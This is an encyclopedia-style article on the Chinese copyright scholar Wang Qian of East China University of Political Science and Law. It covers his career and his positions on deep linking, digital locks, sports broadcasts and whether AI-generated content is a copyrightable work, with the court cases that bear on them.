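# Wang Qian (王迁), copyright scholar at East China University of Political Science and Law

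## Education, university posts and public roles

Wang Qian (王迁) is a Chinese copyright scholar and a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law (ECUPL) in Shanghai. His earlier work dealt mainly with copyright on the internet, and since 2017 he has argued that content an AI system generates on its own is not a copyrightable work. He is not the Wuhan University security researcher Wang Qian (王骞).

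Wang matters in Chinese copyright law partly because he has contributed to it at several stages. He helped draft the national rules on online copyright, belonged to an expert group for the latest revision of the Copyright Law, advised courts that hear copyright cases and went to treaty negotiations with China's delegation. His reputation also appears to be high. 新浪财经's *王迁：AI时代的知识产权保护需与时俱进，更要“以人为本”* (2026), which reproduces an interview Wang gave in April 2026 to the Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), says in its introduction that courts widely cite his opinions and that some have become the prevailing view among judges. However, the introduction names no judgment, and the interview belongs to a series on 25 Shanghai scholars, so some praise is to be expected. The introduction is therefore better evidence of his reputation than of his effect on any particular case.

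### Education and posts at ECUPL

The start of Wang's career is hard to date. Stanford Law School's *Qian Wang* (2019), a speaker biography for a conference on the digital economy, lists his posts, books and honours but not his degrees, where he studied or when he joined ECUPL. Chinese notices from 2020 and 2026 add current titles but also omit his education and promotions.

The earliest datable event in Wang's career is a copyright law course that he began teaching to ECUPL undergraduates in about 2005. In a textbook preface signed in Shanghai in December 2014, he wrote that he was in his tenth year of teaching the subject to them. The school was then a college, 华东政法学院, when he started. It became a university, 华东政法大学, on 9 June 2007, according to a 2022 history of the school in the Shanghai news weekly 新民周刊. A paper from 2005 or 2006 by a Wang Qian at 华东政法学院 therefore comes from the same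 institution.

Wang also wrote in the preface that beginners bring a plain sense of justice to the subject and struggle to see why knowingly buying a pirated book to read, or renting one out, does not infringe copyright. To address this, he taught through real cases and the international treaties behind the Chinese rules.

By 2019 Wang was a professor of law and vice-chair of ECUPL's academic committee, the university's senior body on academic matters. The Stanford biography credits him with more than 100 papers and commentaries by that year. It also lists three books, two on copyright and one on genetic discrimination. A notice for a September 2020 legal conference, 同济大学上海国际知识产权学院's *上海市法学会知识产权法研究会2020年年会暨民法典时代的知识产权立法与司法研讨会* (2020), also lists him as head of ECUPL's intellectual property discipline and as a doctoral supervisor, a status that Chinese universities have traditionally conferred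 separately from a professorship.

Wang still held his main posts in October 2026, when he signed *经过大量AI干预完成的短片是否属于作品*, a reply to a reader in a legal advice column, as professor, doctoral supervisor and vice-chair of the academic committee (Wang, 2026). According to the interview with The Paper, he is in ECUPL's Law School.

### Drafting, advising and negotiating

Wang's first known role in lawmaking was in 2005, when, according to the Stanford biography, he joined the drafting of the Regulation on the Protection of the Right of Communication through Information Networks. That right lets copyright holders control who makes their works available online for people to access on demand. China's legislature had added it to the Copyright Law in 2001 in one short definition. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the Regulation in 2006 to specify what a website must do when a rights holder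 complains, which uses need no permission, and how far the law protects technological measures, the technical locks on access to or use of a work. The biography does not specify which provisions Wang worked on, and his role could have been anything from writing clauses to commenting on other people's.

His second role in legislation was in the expert group for the third amendment of the Copyright Law. 馮's Japanese-language slide presentation *中国著作権法第三次改正* (2020) dates the start of the process to 13 July 2011, when the National Copyright Administration met to choose experts and set up a drafting group. The first draft came out on 31 March 2012, the second on 6 July and the third at the end of October. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the amendment eight years later, on 11 November 2020, and it took effect on 1 June 2021, according to China Justice Observer's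 *Copyright Law of China (2020)* (2020). 馮 attributes the 2001 revision to China's joining the World Trade Organization and the 2010 revision to a case the United States had brought against China there, but sees the third as China's own initiative.

馮 does not list the experts. The July 2011 group is probably the one in Wang's biography, but this is an inference. Wang was still engaged with the amendment near the end of the process. He was scheduled to give a talk of up to fifteen minutes on "several questions in the amendment of the Copyright Law" at the September 2020 conference, less than seven weeks before adoption. None of this shows which parts of the final text, if any, follow his advice.

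Wang has also joined China's delegation to intellectual property treaty negotiations seven times and twice sat on the drafting committee of a diplomatic conference, the meeting at which states settle and adopt a treaty's final text, according to a 2022 feature on ECUPL in 新民周刊. The magazine does not name the treaties. The two committee seats are a more specific credential than most of the others on his record because the drafting committee works on the wording of the treaty itself.

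The Stanford biography lists Wang as an intellectual property adviser to the 2010 Shanghai Expo, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court and the Beijing High Court. It gives no dates for these posts and does not describe the advice, so they are hard to assess. The Shanghai court opened at the end of 2014, so Wang's appointment there must date from between then and 2019. Wang also sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of the Copyright Society of the USA*, the only foreign post in the biography.

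His honours are also poorly dated. The best documented is the Ministry of Education's title of Chang Jiang youth scholar, which Wang held by 2019. The biography lists three more without years or awarding bodies: one for his influence on the protection of intellectual property in China, one for his contribution to copyright protection, and one naming him an "outstanding young jurist" of Shanghai. The last is probably the Shanghai Outstanding Young and Middle-Aged Jurist award, which the Shanghai Law Society gives for professional achievement and contribution to the law. The law school of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reported that members of its staff won it in 2006, 2009 and 2012, so the society appears to give it about every three years.

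### How a scholar's view reaches a Chinese court

Court judgments in China do not generally bind later courts, whereas a scholar who persuades a senior court in England or the United States has changed the law for the courts below it. Chinese judges decide from the statute and from the Supreme People's Court's judicial interpretations, which are general rules on how to apply a statute and which lower courts must follow. The Supreme People's Court also selects some "guiding cases" that judges are supposed to take into account. A scholar who wants lasting influence therefore has reason to care about the written rules at least as much as about single cases.

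On 20 August 2026 the Supreme People's Court published amendments to its interpretation on civil copyright disputes, in force from 1 September. For *斩断互联网“免费搭车”行为 最高法新规解读*, a report for a Shenzhen news site, 张 and 刘 (2026) asked the lawyer Huang Zhiming to explain them. Under the old wording, a work became public only if the copyright holder released it or allowed someone else to. The court deleted that condition, so a novel that a hacker steals and posts online now counts as made public, and the author no longer has to argue over who released it. The court also settled that websites must get permission before republishing an article, because they cannot rely on the statutory licence that lets newspapers and magazines reprint each other's articles and pay afterwards. In November, 人民网's *以完善著作权裁判规则助推文化繁荣* (2026), on the *People's Daily* website, described the interpretation as guidance for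 deciding copyright disputes. Neither account connects Wang with the changes.

Wang advised the Beijing High Court at some point before 2019. High courts below the national level also write guidance, and in April 2018 this court issued a guide to trying copyright infringement cases (北京市高级人民法院, 2018). The guide has eleven chapters and more than 20,000 characters. It covers what is protected, who owns it, which defences are available and how to treat online infringement, and it overrides the court's earlier provisions where they conflict. Whether Wang had any part in it is unknown, but an adviser to a court that writes such guidance has a route to judges that someone who only writes articles lacks.

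Judges can also use scholarship directly. They may not base a decision on a professor's article as they would on a statute, but the Supreme People's Court's 2018 guidance on reasoning in judgments allows them to support their reasons with legal theory and prevailing academic opinion. It therefore matters whether a view becomes the accepted one among scholars, which gives some practical meaning to The Paper's remark about Wang's positions and the prevailing view.

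Scholars who help judges in this way mostly interpret unclear text, as Wang did in his 2014 preface. The Copyright Law then in force gave authors control over communicating a broadcast work to the public "以有线传播或者转播的方式". The Chinese phrase is ambiguous. "By wire" (有线) can modify both verbs, so that the right covers only transmission and retransmission by wire, or it can modify only the first, so that the right also covers wireless retransmission. On the first reading, a station that picked up a broadcast and sent it out again over the air would fall outside this part of the right. Wang argued for the second reading because the provision derives from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, whose text and authoritative commentary support it.

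The argument depends on a premise found throughout the preface, that many Chinese copyright provisions come straight from treaties and nobody may interpret them in conflict with those treaties. Judges who accept this will need someone who knows the treaties well. The method will be less persuasive to those who think Chinese courts should adapt the law to Chinese conditions.

### Work, originality, expression and compilation

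Much of Wang's writing depends on a few terms, the first of which is "work" (作品), the thing that copyright protects. Under Article 3 of the Copyright Law, a work is an intellectual achievement in literature, art or science that is original and can be expressed in some form. If a picture or text is not a work, nobody has an author's copyright in it, however much it cost to make.

Originality (独创性) is the condition that causes most of the difficulty. The author must have created the work rather than copied it, and it must show some creative choice, but it need not be novel or of high quality. This definition is hard to apply to marginal cases, and Wang's preface lists several that scholars and courts had not resolved. An exact copy of a painting made by hand takes great skill, but it may be only a reproduction. A scholar who adds punctuation to an unpunctuated ancient Chinese text makes many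 judgements about meaning, but the words are all someone else's, and a correct reading may leave little to choose.

Copyright also covers only how an author expresses an idea, and anyone may use the idea itself. Lawyers call this the idea–expression distinction. 雷 (2023) explains it with two Tang dynasty poets in *著作权侵权面面观*, a set of lecture slides from Sichuan University. Li Bai raises his head to look at the bright moon, then lowers it and thinks of home. Du Fu writes that the dew turns white from tonight, and that the moon is brighter in his home town. Both poems are about homesickness on a moonlit night. Had copyright existed, each poet could have owned his lines but not that theme.

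The same rule applies to scholarship, so a researcher who restates a colleague's theory in entirely new words does not infringe copyright. 雷 warns students that a university can still punish the researcher for misconduct for not crediting the theory, because the Ministry of Education's rules on academic misconduct cover taking other people's findings as well as their sentences.

A compilation work (汇编作品) is one whose originality lies in the selection or arrangement of material. The material can be other people's works, extracts from them, or facts and data that copyright does not protect. In his advice column, Wang used the example of an academic journal that chooses ten papers for each issue from more than 300 submissions. The choice is original, so the issue as a whole is a compilation work, separate from the papers in it. Scanning the whole issue and putting it online without permission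 infringes the copyright in every paper and in the compilation. Uploading one paper infringes only the copyright in that paper, because a single paper does not reproduce the editors' selection. If the collected items are not themselves works, taking just one of them infringes no copyright.

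## Books and articles on copyright and the internet

Wang wrote a book on genetic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people because of their genes. Stanford Law School lists no publisher or year for it, but it is probably an early work, since he was already working on copyright by 2005.

### The books

Wang's 知识产权法教程 is an introductory textbook on intellectual property law. A course reading list at UESTC, a university in Chengdu, lists the sixth edition as published by China Renmin University Press in 2019, and a seventh followed in 2021. The same press published his copyright textbook, 著作权法, in 2015 and a second edition in 2023. The copyright textbook has nine chapters, which start with what counts as a work, move on to authors' rights and their limits and then infringement, and end with technological measures.

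His specialist books deal with the internet. 网络版权法 (China Renmin University Press, 2008) covers online copyright law generally, and 网络环境中的著作权保护研究 (Law Press, 2011) is a longer study of the same field. The third, 版权法对技术措施的保护与规制研究 (China Renmin University Press, 2018), examines both the protection (保护) and the regulation (规制) of technological measures, which are both essential to Wang's position.

### Who communicates a film online?

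Suppose company B buys a licence for a film and stores it on its own server. Company A has no licence, but it makes an app that displays the film's poster. When a user taps the poster, the app requests the file from B's server. The server streams the film to the user's phone, so A never holds a copy. The film plays inside A's app, without B's name or advertisements.

If A has communicated the film to the public, it has directly infringed the right of communication through information networks. Under the server test, A has not communicated the film, because only B placed it on a server open to the public, and B has a licence. Under the user perception test, A has communicated it, because users will think the film comes from A. The similar "substantial presentation" test gives the same result whatever users believe, because A has shown the film as part of its own product, even if a label names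 B as the source.

In *论提供“深层链接”行为的法律定性及其规制* (2016), an article on deep links (links that go past a site's home page to an inner page or a file), Wang explains why the choice of test made little difference for years. Most films and songs online used to be pirated, so the site hosting the file was a direct infringer and a company that knowingly linked to it was jointly liable. The copyright holder could recover just as much in damages by suing over the link as assistance rather than as direct infringement.

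The holder did have to show that the company knew, or had reason to know, of the infringement. Wang's slides *DMCA对中国网络服务提供者责任的影响* (2016) trace this part of the law to the US "red flag" standard, under which a service loses its protection if it ignores obvious signs of infringement. They give two examples from Shanghai. In 2008 the city's High Court held that the operator of the POCO platform must have known, or at least should have known, that a user's download address for the film 杀破狼 was unauthorised, given the poster and synopsis on display. In 2010 an intermediate court ruled against the video site Tudou, partly because it had set up a separate film and television channel but had taken no effective steps against piracy.

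This route stopped working when video sites began to buy licences, because if B is licensed, A is not assisting a direct infringer. Yet A can gather films from many licensed sites into one free app and sell advertising around them, while the sites that paid for the films lose viewers. Some courts and scholars responded by treating the link itself as communication. Wang agrees that such apps do harm but thinks this is the wrong remedy.

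Wang accepts appearances as evidence, so if a film plays inside A's app, a court may presume that A stores it and leave A to prove otherwise. But once A has proved that it only links to the film, the court should decide on the facts. He argues that two acts can have similar effects and still differ in law. For example, selling a music CD and offering the same songs for download both leave the customer with a copy. The customer may resell the CD but may not put the downloaded file back online.

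Wang also compares links to a music site's home page, its music page and a single song file. In all three cases, the person posting the link publishes an address, but under the substantial presentation test only the link to the song file is communication, because the song plays without the user leaving the linking page. By the same reasoning, a blogger who links to an article stored as a document, or a teacher who lists papers for students to open, would also be communicating those works.

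Supporters of the test have tried to spare such people. One proposal exempts bare file addresses and keeps liability for polished pages with posters and a built-in player. Wang replies that liability would then depend on page design, which is like judging whether someone is performing by their clothes. Another proposal treats some links as fair use, but China's quotation exception covers limited borrowing to introduce or discuss a work, and most links just help people find the whole work.

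Wang's own theory is that an act of communication must create a "source of communication" (传播源), a point from which the work travels to the public. A link usually offers another route to a source that already exists. In the example, if B deletes the film, A can no longer play it.

He developed the idea in *著作权法中传播权的体系* (2021), an article that divides communication into on-site and remote according to whether people can perceive the work directly from its source, regardless of distance. If the tenor Luciano Pavarotti sang in a Roman arena and people heard him several hundred metres away, that would still be on-site performance, because they needed only their ears. A bar's television also communicates on-site to the customers in front of it. If an internet café has a film server and fifty computers in one room, the communication is remote even across a few metres, because nobody can perceive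 the file on the server directly and the network has to transmit it.

### What courts and critics made of the server test

Beijing's High Court had adopted something close to the server test in its May 2010 guidance. In a commentary on the guidance, 陈容 and 李宁 (2010) explain that communication meant uploading a work or otherwise placing it on a server open to the public. The court classed linking, search and storage for users as assistance.

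The best-known test came in October 2016, when the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided Tencent v. Yilian. Tencent held the online rights to a television series that Yilian's app played from another company's licensed site. A district court had found infringement, but the Intellectual Property Court reversed that decision. Wan (2017), in *Deep linking does not constitute a “Making Available to the Public”*, calls the ruling a landmark for the server test. Wan adds that the court said deep links might still involve joint infringement, unfair competition or the circumvention of technological measures.

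This is close to Wang's position. His remedy for harmful apps is the ban on breaking technological measures. If B requires a paid login and A's app gets round it, the law can stop A without treating the link as an act of communication. But if B shows the film free with advertisements and no technological measure, the ban doesn't apply, and B has to rely on unfair competition law.

Jiang Ge (2021), in *著作权直接侵权认定中的“用户感知”因素*, challenges Wang's premise that perception is irrelevant to defining an infringing act. Courts already consider the audience's perception when they decide whether one work copies another, because the value of a work depends on how people experience it. Jiang, who teaches at Tsinghua University, sees the server test as an exception resting on technical detail. The comparison with copying is limited, because an audience can judge whether two songs sound alike but has no special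 knowledge of which company sent the file. Jiang's point about value is harder to answer, since A's app takes B's viewers wherever the film is stored.

Jiang's alternative, set out in *深層鏈接直接侵權責任認定的實質提供標準*, depends on how far the linking site selects the content and controls its display and transmission. More selection and control strengthen the case for direct liability, but some deep links would remain lawful. This partly addresses Wang's worry about bloggers and teachers, though it makes liability somewhat less certain. Liu Yinliang makes a simpler distinction in *信息网络传播权框架下深层链接的法律性质探究*. A link that sends users to the other site only indicates where the work is, while one that delivers the work on the linking site provides it and can infringe directly.

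Neither camp has won. Liu describes court rulings as swinging from side to side, and *深层链接著作权侵权认定的实证研究* (2024), a study of 140 Chinese cases, still treats the question as open. In those cases, where the linked copy was lawful, results depended significantly on whether the link had reached a "new public", meaning people the copyright holder had not taken into account when first releasing the work. European Union law uses this criterion, which is not part of either the server test or the perception test.

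### How far to protect digital locks

If technological measures are to cover what Wang excludes from the communication right, it matters which measures the law protects and against whom. Wang had addressed the justification for protecting them in an article that Hokkaido University published in Japanese translation in 2012.

The two 1996 treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization that extended copyright to the internet require countries to protect "effective" technological measures. In an extract from his 2018 book, Wang traces the word "effective" to wording that the African group of countries put forward at the conference. It was not in the basic proposal for either treaty, and the delegations never discussed what it meant, so each country has had to define it. Wang argues that a court should ask whether protecting a measure serves the purposes of copyright law, as well as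 whether the measure exists.

A Shanghai case illustrates the effect such a limit can have, though it is not evidence of Wang's influence. The company Jingdiao sold engraving machines whose software saved its output in an encrypted format, so that only Jingdiao's machines could read it. A competitor built a machine that could also read the format. In 2006 the Shanghai High Court refused to treat the encryption as a protected technological measure, because it tied customers to the machine and did not prevent copying of the software. The Supreme People's Court later made this a guiding case.

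In *论禁止规避技术措施的范围* (2016), Wang also argues that China should ban supplying the means of circumvention, such as a cracking program, but should not ban individuals from getting past a lock. He reasons that getting past a lock does not itself infringe copyright, that a ban is hard to enforce in private homes, and that some people break locks for purposes that copyright permits. Article 4 of the 2006 Regulation, which Wang helped draft, is stricter and prohibits both the act and the supply of tools, subject to exceptions.

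The proposal would mostly help people with technical skill, because it lets readers circumvent encryption without letting them obtain tools, and few can break encryption without somebody else's tool. *版权技术措施制度的体系化构造* (2024), by Wang Yinghang of South China Normal University, also proposes banning only the supply of tools and services, but adds a lawful way to get help with permitted uses. The article also proposes that the law require companies to disclose their locks and expressly forbid abuse of those locks.

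Wang Qian wants stronger protection in some areas. In *立法修改視角下的技術措施保護範圍* he criticises the 2020 Copyright Law for taking its definition of technological measures from the Regulation, which was written for online communication. The definition therefore leaves out locks that stop people running software without permission or copying a work. Wang thinks this breaches the treaties and suggests filling the gap with implementing rules or a judicial interpretation. He finds a similar fault in the 2020 change to the Criminal Law, which covers circumvention but does not expressly cover the supply of tools. He would read the offence to include suppliers because he regards them as the main danger.

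### Live football and the Sina case

The dispute over sports broadcasts went against Wang's position. The portal Sina held an exclusive licence to show Chinese Super League football online, and its rival iFeng offered live streams of two matches. On 30 June 2015 the Chaoyang District Court in Beijing held that the footage was a copyright work. China IPR's *Beijing Court Grants Copyright Protection to Live Sports Broadcast* (2015) quotes the court's definition of originality, which required independent creation without imitating or plagiarising another's work.

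Wang criticised the ruling in a 2016 article, *论体育赛事现场直播画面的著作权保护*. Chinese law then gave film-like works full copyright, but gave mere video recordings only a narrower "neighbouring" right of the kind that protects performers, record producers and broadcasters. Wang inferred that a work needed more originality than a recording. The director of a live match chooses among cameras and replays, but the game, professional convention and viewers' expectations determine much of the choice. In Wang's view, the choice that remained did not make the footage original enough to be a work.

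The Beijing Intellectual Property Court reached the same conclusion on appeal in 2018. According to Dechert's *Beijing IP Court Finds Live Football Broadcasts Not Copyrightable*, the court held that the broadcasts were not original enough and did not meet the fixation requirement, under which images must be recorded in some medium. In September 2020 the Beijing High Court retried the case and reversed again. It held that film-like works differ from recordings in whether they have originality, not in how much they have, and that the directors' choices made the broadcasts original. It also found that the footage met the fixation requirement.

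Wang's reading requires judges to measure degrees of creativity with no clear scale. The High Court's reading leaves little in the category of video recordings except mechanical filming, which makes it hard to explain why the legislature created a separate right.

The result mattered because broadcasters had few other rights online. In *论我国《著作权法》中的“转播”* (2014), Wang had also argued that their retransmission right did not extend to the internet. If both views were right, the victim of an unauthorised stream had to rely on unfair competition law. According to the law firm Guantao, Chinese courts had mostly dealt with such claims under that law.

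The 2020 amendment extended the broadcasters' right to cover simultaneous online retransmission. That right belongs to radio and television stations, so a portal such as Sina would need a licence from one. However, the statute describes it only as a right to "prohibit" certain uses. Wang argues in *许可权抑或禁止权* (2023) that a right to prohibit includes the power to license. In the wider debate, Zhang Xinfeng's *我国体育赛事视听信息的知识产权保护模式* (2023) found no consensus in China and proposed a separate right for event organisers.

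### Do courts follow Wang?

The Paper's statement that judgments widely cite Wang is unconfirmed, since none of the rulings above is known to cite him. Their results can be compared with his views, but that shows only whether the courts agreed with him. The Beijing courts' support for the server test and the 2018 Sina judgment both match his view. The final Sina judgment rejects it, and the deep-link cases as a whole are divided.

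A court that agreed with Wang was not necessarily influenced by him. The Supreme People's Court treated films on an internet café's own network as online communication in 2010, eleven years before Wang explained in an article why that was right. Wang also cites contradictory judgments on private cinemas that let customers stream films from commercial video sites. A Ningbo court found a breach of the right of communication through information networks, while a Shanghai court found a breach of the projection right, which covers showing a film to people who are present. The Paper's remark about the prevailing view may well be true of particular points, but it is not true of the two disputes that drew the most attention.

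### Settled concepts and new technology

In these writings, Wang looks for an existing legal concept that covers a new technology before asking for a new one. His 2013 article on the software plug-in 彩虹显, *论软件作品修改权*, starts from the legal definition of a program as a sequence of coded instructions. He argues that a tool that changes the results while a program runs, without altering those instructions, therefore does not infringe the right to modify it. He treats live webcasting the same way in *論《著作權法》對“網播”的規制*. The old broadcasting right, copied from the Berne Convention, did not cover a programme that began online, so courts had to use the law's catch-all right until the 2020 amendment widened the broadcasting right.

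The Music Copyright Society of China, which manages songwriters' rights, told Wang that it had sued over on-demand recordings of streamers singing but not over the live singing, because there was no agreement on which right covered the live singing.

The method does not always give one answer. In his 2014 article, Wang interpreted "retransmission" (转播) as covering the internet in the authors' right but not in the broadcasters' right. He based the first reading on the Berne Convention and the wording of nearby clauses, and the second on the legislature's having had traditional television in mind. In 2021 he criticised the legislature for using one term in two senses within the same statute. These positions are compatible if legislators are responsible for consistency and judges must interpret the statute as it stands. Still, his readings depend heavily on the choice between treaty text and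 legislative purpose, and another scholar could weigh them differently.

Wang defends the general approach on the grounds that copyright has needed little change. In the 新浪财经 interview, he counted only "one and a half" new kinds of work that countries have generally accepted since the last substantive revision of the Berne Convention in 1971. He counted computer programs as one and the extension of compilation works as a half.

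## The first writing on AI-generated content, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 Wang applied the same approach to computers that wrote news, composed poems and drew pictures.

### What computers were writing and drawing

By the end of 2014 the Associated Press had used software to write 4,400 reports on company earnings. On 10 September 2015 Tencent's finance site published a story on consumer prices that its program Dreamwriter had written. *The Next Rembrandt* (2016) was a 3D-printed portrait in Rembrandt's style. AI technology produced it solely from his works, according to *The concept of originality in the copyright issue of AI-generated works*. In May 2017 a Chinese publisher released 阳光失了玻璃窗, a book of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice (小冰), and promoted it as the first collection written entirely by AI.

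Proposals to protect such output already existed. In 2016 Cao Yuan argued in the journal 科技与法律 for copyright protection of AI creations, and a motion before the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" with rights and duties.

Wang's article *论人工智能生成的内容在著作权法中的定性* ("The legal nature of AI-generated content under copyright law") appeared in the fifth 2017 issue of 法律科学. The same issue carried articles by Wu Handong and Yi Jiming, two well-known intellectual property scholars who thought AI output could be a work.

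### Wang's argument

Wang accepted that a robot's portrait sketch or financial report could be almost indistinguishable from a person's. He thought that whether it was a work depended on how it was produced, not on this resemblance. The fullest contemporary account of his reasoning is a critic's point-by-point reply, Li Weimin's *人工智能智力成果在著作权法的正确定性* (2018).

Wang started from the factual premise that all AI output up to then came from applying algorithms, rules and templates. In a simple earnings report, for example, the template is a paragraph with gaps for the company's name and profit, a rule selects "rose" or "fell", and an algorithm carries out the steps in order. Given the same figures, the program will produce the same report. Wang attributed any intelligence in the process to the people who had designed it. He concluded that the process left the AI no room for ingenuity of its own,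 so the result could not show an author's individuality and was not original.

In the article, he also argued from the purpose of copyright, as Yu Wenwen (2022) sets out in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属*. Copyright lets authors stop others from copying or distributing their works without permission, so they can charge for permission. The income allows them to live decently and keep writing, and their example encourages young people to do the same. Legal protection will not lead an animal or a machine to create more.

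The premise about algorithms and templates fits an earnings report well, but it was already less convincing for systems that learned from large amounts of data. Li Weimin cited the Go program AlphaGo as evidence that machines could go beyond what people had taught them. A program can also produce varied output by using random numbers. Wang could reply that random variation isn't creative choice either, but he would then be relying on the absence of a human author rather than on the output being fixed in advance.

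The argument from incentives does not depend on how good the machine is. Its weakness is that it covers only the machine, while the companies that build AI systems and the people who use them do respond to money.

### Output that nobody labels

Wang recognised that users might put their own names on AI-generated content. Chinese law presumes that the person named as author is the author unless someone proves otherwise. He wrote that if the user doesn't disclose the use of AI and nobody can show how the content was made, a court will treat it as a work and the user as its author, with all the usual rights.

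Li Weimin considers this a contradiction, because the same text is a work only if the user doesn't disclose that AI generated it. He compares it to saying that a child exists only if nobody names the parents. But Wang was describing what a court can establish from the evidence. If a student signs a friend's poem, a court may presume that the student wrote it until the friend produces the drafts, but the presumption doesn't make the student the author.

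Li makes a better point when he says that a signature is evidence of who made a work but cannot show that a work exists. Wang would have to answer that a court will infer this from the text's appearance, as it does with any ordinary article. Most cases would probably go that way, but then appearance, which Wang rejects as a legal test, often decides the matter in practice. This also rewards people for concealing that AI generated a text. Yu would address the problem by letting courts divide the burden of proof according to what each side can show. Anyone who proved that AI had generated the content without human involvement could use it freely, as long as they labelled it as AI-generated.

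### Should only the result count?

Li Weimin mainly objects that copyright protects expression, not the process behind it. He cites the United States Copyright Act and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, both of which exclude procedures and methods of operation from protection. He argues that protection doesn't depend on what materials a painter used, so it should not depend on whether a writer used templates.

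These provisions do not fully support Li's argument. They prevent someone from owning a method, but they do not stop a court from considering how a text was made when it decides whether the text is original. Li accepts that originality requires independent creation, and that two people who independently produce similar works each hold a copyright. A court cannot tell independent creation from copying by looking only at the result. Wan Yong and Li Yalan later made this argument in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法* (2025), saying that a theory that ignores the creative process cannot explain independent creation or the coexistence of such copyrights.

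Li's practical objection is stronger. When a person and a program both contribute to a text, an outsider may be unable to tell which of them produced a given sentence. Applying Wang's test requires this information, and the person who has it will often be the one claiming copyright.

Other supporters of a result-based test differed over what the result had to show. Wu Handong doubted that a robot could be a legal person but thought content it completed independently was a work. Shi Guanbin, in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), looked for an objective difference from existing works. Sun Shan, whose 2018 article Yu quotes, would presume an intellectual achievement if the system could generate a certain number of outputs without repeating itself. Sun's test is easy to apply, but a program that shuffled words at random might well pass it.

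### Proposals to make the user or investor the author

Wang held that AI-generated content was not a work, so he did not have to decide who owned the rights in it, but his opponents did. Yi Jiming wanted the designer, owner and user of an AI system to decide this by contract, with the rights going to the owner if they had not done so. Shi reached a similar result by treating a robot's output as the indirect creation of the robot's owner.

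Li Weimin preferred to treat the investor, manager or operator of an AI system as the author of its output. This would extend the American rule on works made for hire, under which an employer counts as the author of what an employee writes. As a stopgap, he suggested treating AI output like an "orphan work", a work whose copyright holder nobody can identify or find. A public body would license its use, and the fees would be held on deposit. Li took this mechanism from a 2013 article by Wang, who had designed it for works with human authors.

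Chinese law already deems a company the author of a work when the company organises the work's creation, the work represents the company's will and the company takes responsibility for it. Li saw this as proof that an author need not be human. But employees still write the work, and the rule changes only which of the parties involved counts as its author. Finding an author for something nobody created would be a larger step.

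Some scholars accepted that AI output was not a work but wanted to protect the investment behind it. In 2018, Tao Qian proposed a neighbouring right for the data processor, like the one in video recordings. Wang's point that machines need no encouragement does not answer this proposal. Yu replies that developers can already earn a return through copyright or patents on the software, so a right in the output would reward them twice. This argument is weaker for a user who pays to run somebody else's system, though Yu thinks unfair competition law may help in that case.

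### Feilin v. Baidu

The Beijing Internet Court issued the first of two early rulings in April 2019, in case (2018) 京0491民初239. The Feilin law firm had published a data analysis of court cases involving Beijing's film industry on its WeChat account on 9 September 2018. The next day the article appeared on Baijiahao, a content platform run by Baidu, according to China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer-generated content put to test* (2019). Feilin sued Baidu, which replied that the article had been generated by legal statistics software and so was not the firm's own intellectual work.

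The court protected the text but not the charts. Managing IP's *Can AI-created works be copyrighted?* attributes this to the charts having come from software rather than a person. The judgment gave the more specific reason that the charts differed in shape only because the data differed, and that people who put the same data through the same software would get the same chart. This reasoning is very close to Wang's argument about fixed outcomes.

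The court also considered the report that the legal database could generate automatically. It accepted that such a report might show some originality in how it selected and analysed data, but held that a work must still come from a natural person. The developer had not entered the search terms, and the user had done little more than enter them, so the report did not express the ideas of either, and neither could sign it as author. The court said the report should carry a notice identifying the software.

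Wang and the court reached the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons. Wang had denied that AI output could be original, whereas the court allowed that it might be and relied on the lack of a human author. The court added that the public could not use the report freely, because both the developer and the user had invested in it and deserved some protection. Wang's 2017 argument gives no basis for that. The discussion had little effect on the outcome, because the court found that Feilin had written its own text. Baidu had to pay 1,560 yuan.

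### The Dreamwriter case

Tencent v. Yingxun, case (2019) 粤0305民初14010, concerned the kind of writing that Wang had used as an example. In August 2018, Tencent published a Dreamwriter report on the stock market, with a note at the end that Tencent's robot had written it automatically. Yingxun copied the report onto its website without permission. The Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent on 24 December 2019, the date given in *Shenzhen Tencent v. Shanghai Yingxun* (2022), a case summary that the World Intellectual Property Organization circulated at a forum for judges.

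Yu sets out the facts as the court found them. Tencent's editors said what they needed, supplied model articles, helped revise the templates and set the conditions that would trigger a report. A product team turned these requests into a design, and engineers built and maintained the system. Dreamwriter then worked in four stages: it gathered data, wrote an article when a trigger condition was met, checked the text and distributed it. Tencent's staff had chosen the types of data, the templates and the body of sample language, and arranged the training of the checking algorithm.

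Li Yu (2023) explains in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* that the court considered both the article's outward form and how it was made. The court held that the staff's choices were intellectual activity directly connected with the article's wording. The staff made these choices before the article was written, but the court attributed the delay to the nature of the tool. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judges refused to regard Dreamwriter as the creator and rejected the view that the article resulted merely from running established rules, algorithms and templates. The court treated Tencent as the author under the rule on companies and awarded it 1,500 yuan.

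Like Wang, the judges looked at the process and required human creation. But Wang had looked at the moment when the program runs and found no room for choice, while the judges included the earlier work of the people who set it up. Under Wang's approach, the note at the end of the article should have weakened Tencent's claim, because it openly attributed the text to a robot. The court instead took the name "Tencent" in the note as a sign that the company accepted responsibility for the article.

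One objection to the ruling is that Tencent's staff made their choices for a whole class of reports, before anyone knew how the market would move that day. They may have created an original template without creating the articles the program later generated from it. However, the template and sample language determined much of the wording, more than a user's search terms do in a legal database. This difference could reconcile the two judgments, but neither court said how closely a person's choices must be linked to the final text.

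Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin (2023), in *生成式AI的作品认定与版权归属*, describe the result-based test as the mainstream view and say that courts had adopted it. The two cases do not support this, as both courts asked what people had contributed. Yu's position in 2022 is closer to the rulings. She thought that existing AI was a tool under human control, so its users could hold copyright under the ordinary rules. She accepted Wang's conclusion only for systems that chose their own subjects and gathered their own material, which implies that Wang's principle was right but had been applied too early.

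## The dispute over generative AI, 2023 to 2026

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 undermined the factual premise of Wang's 2017 article, that AI output comes from fixed rules and templates. A large language model learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and predicts what comes next, so nobody writes its sentences in advance. Anyone could now type a prompt and get an essay or a picture, and more scholars began to treat AI as the user's tool and the output as the user's work.

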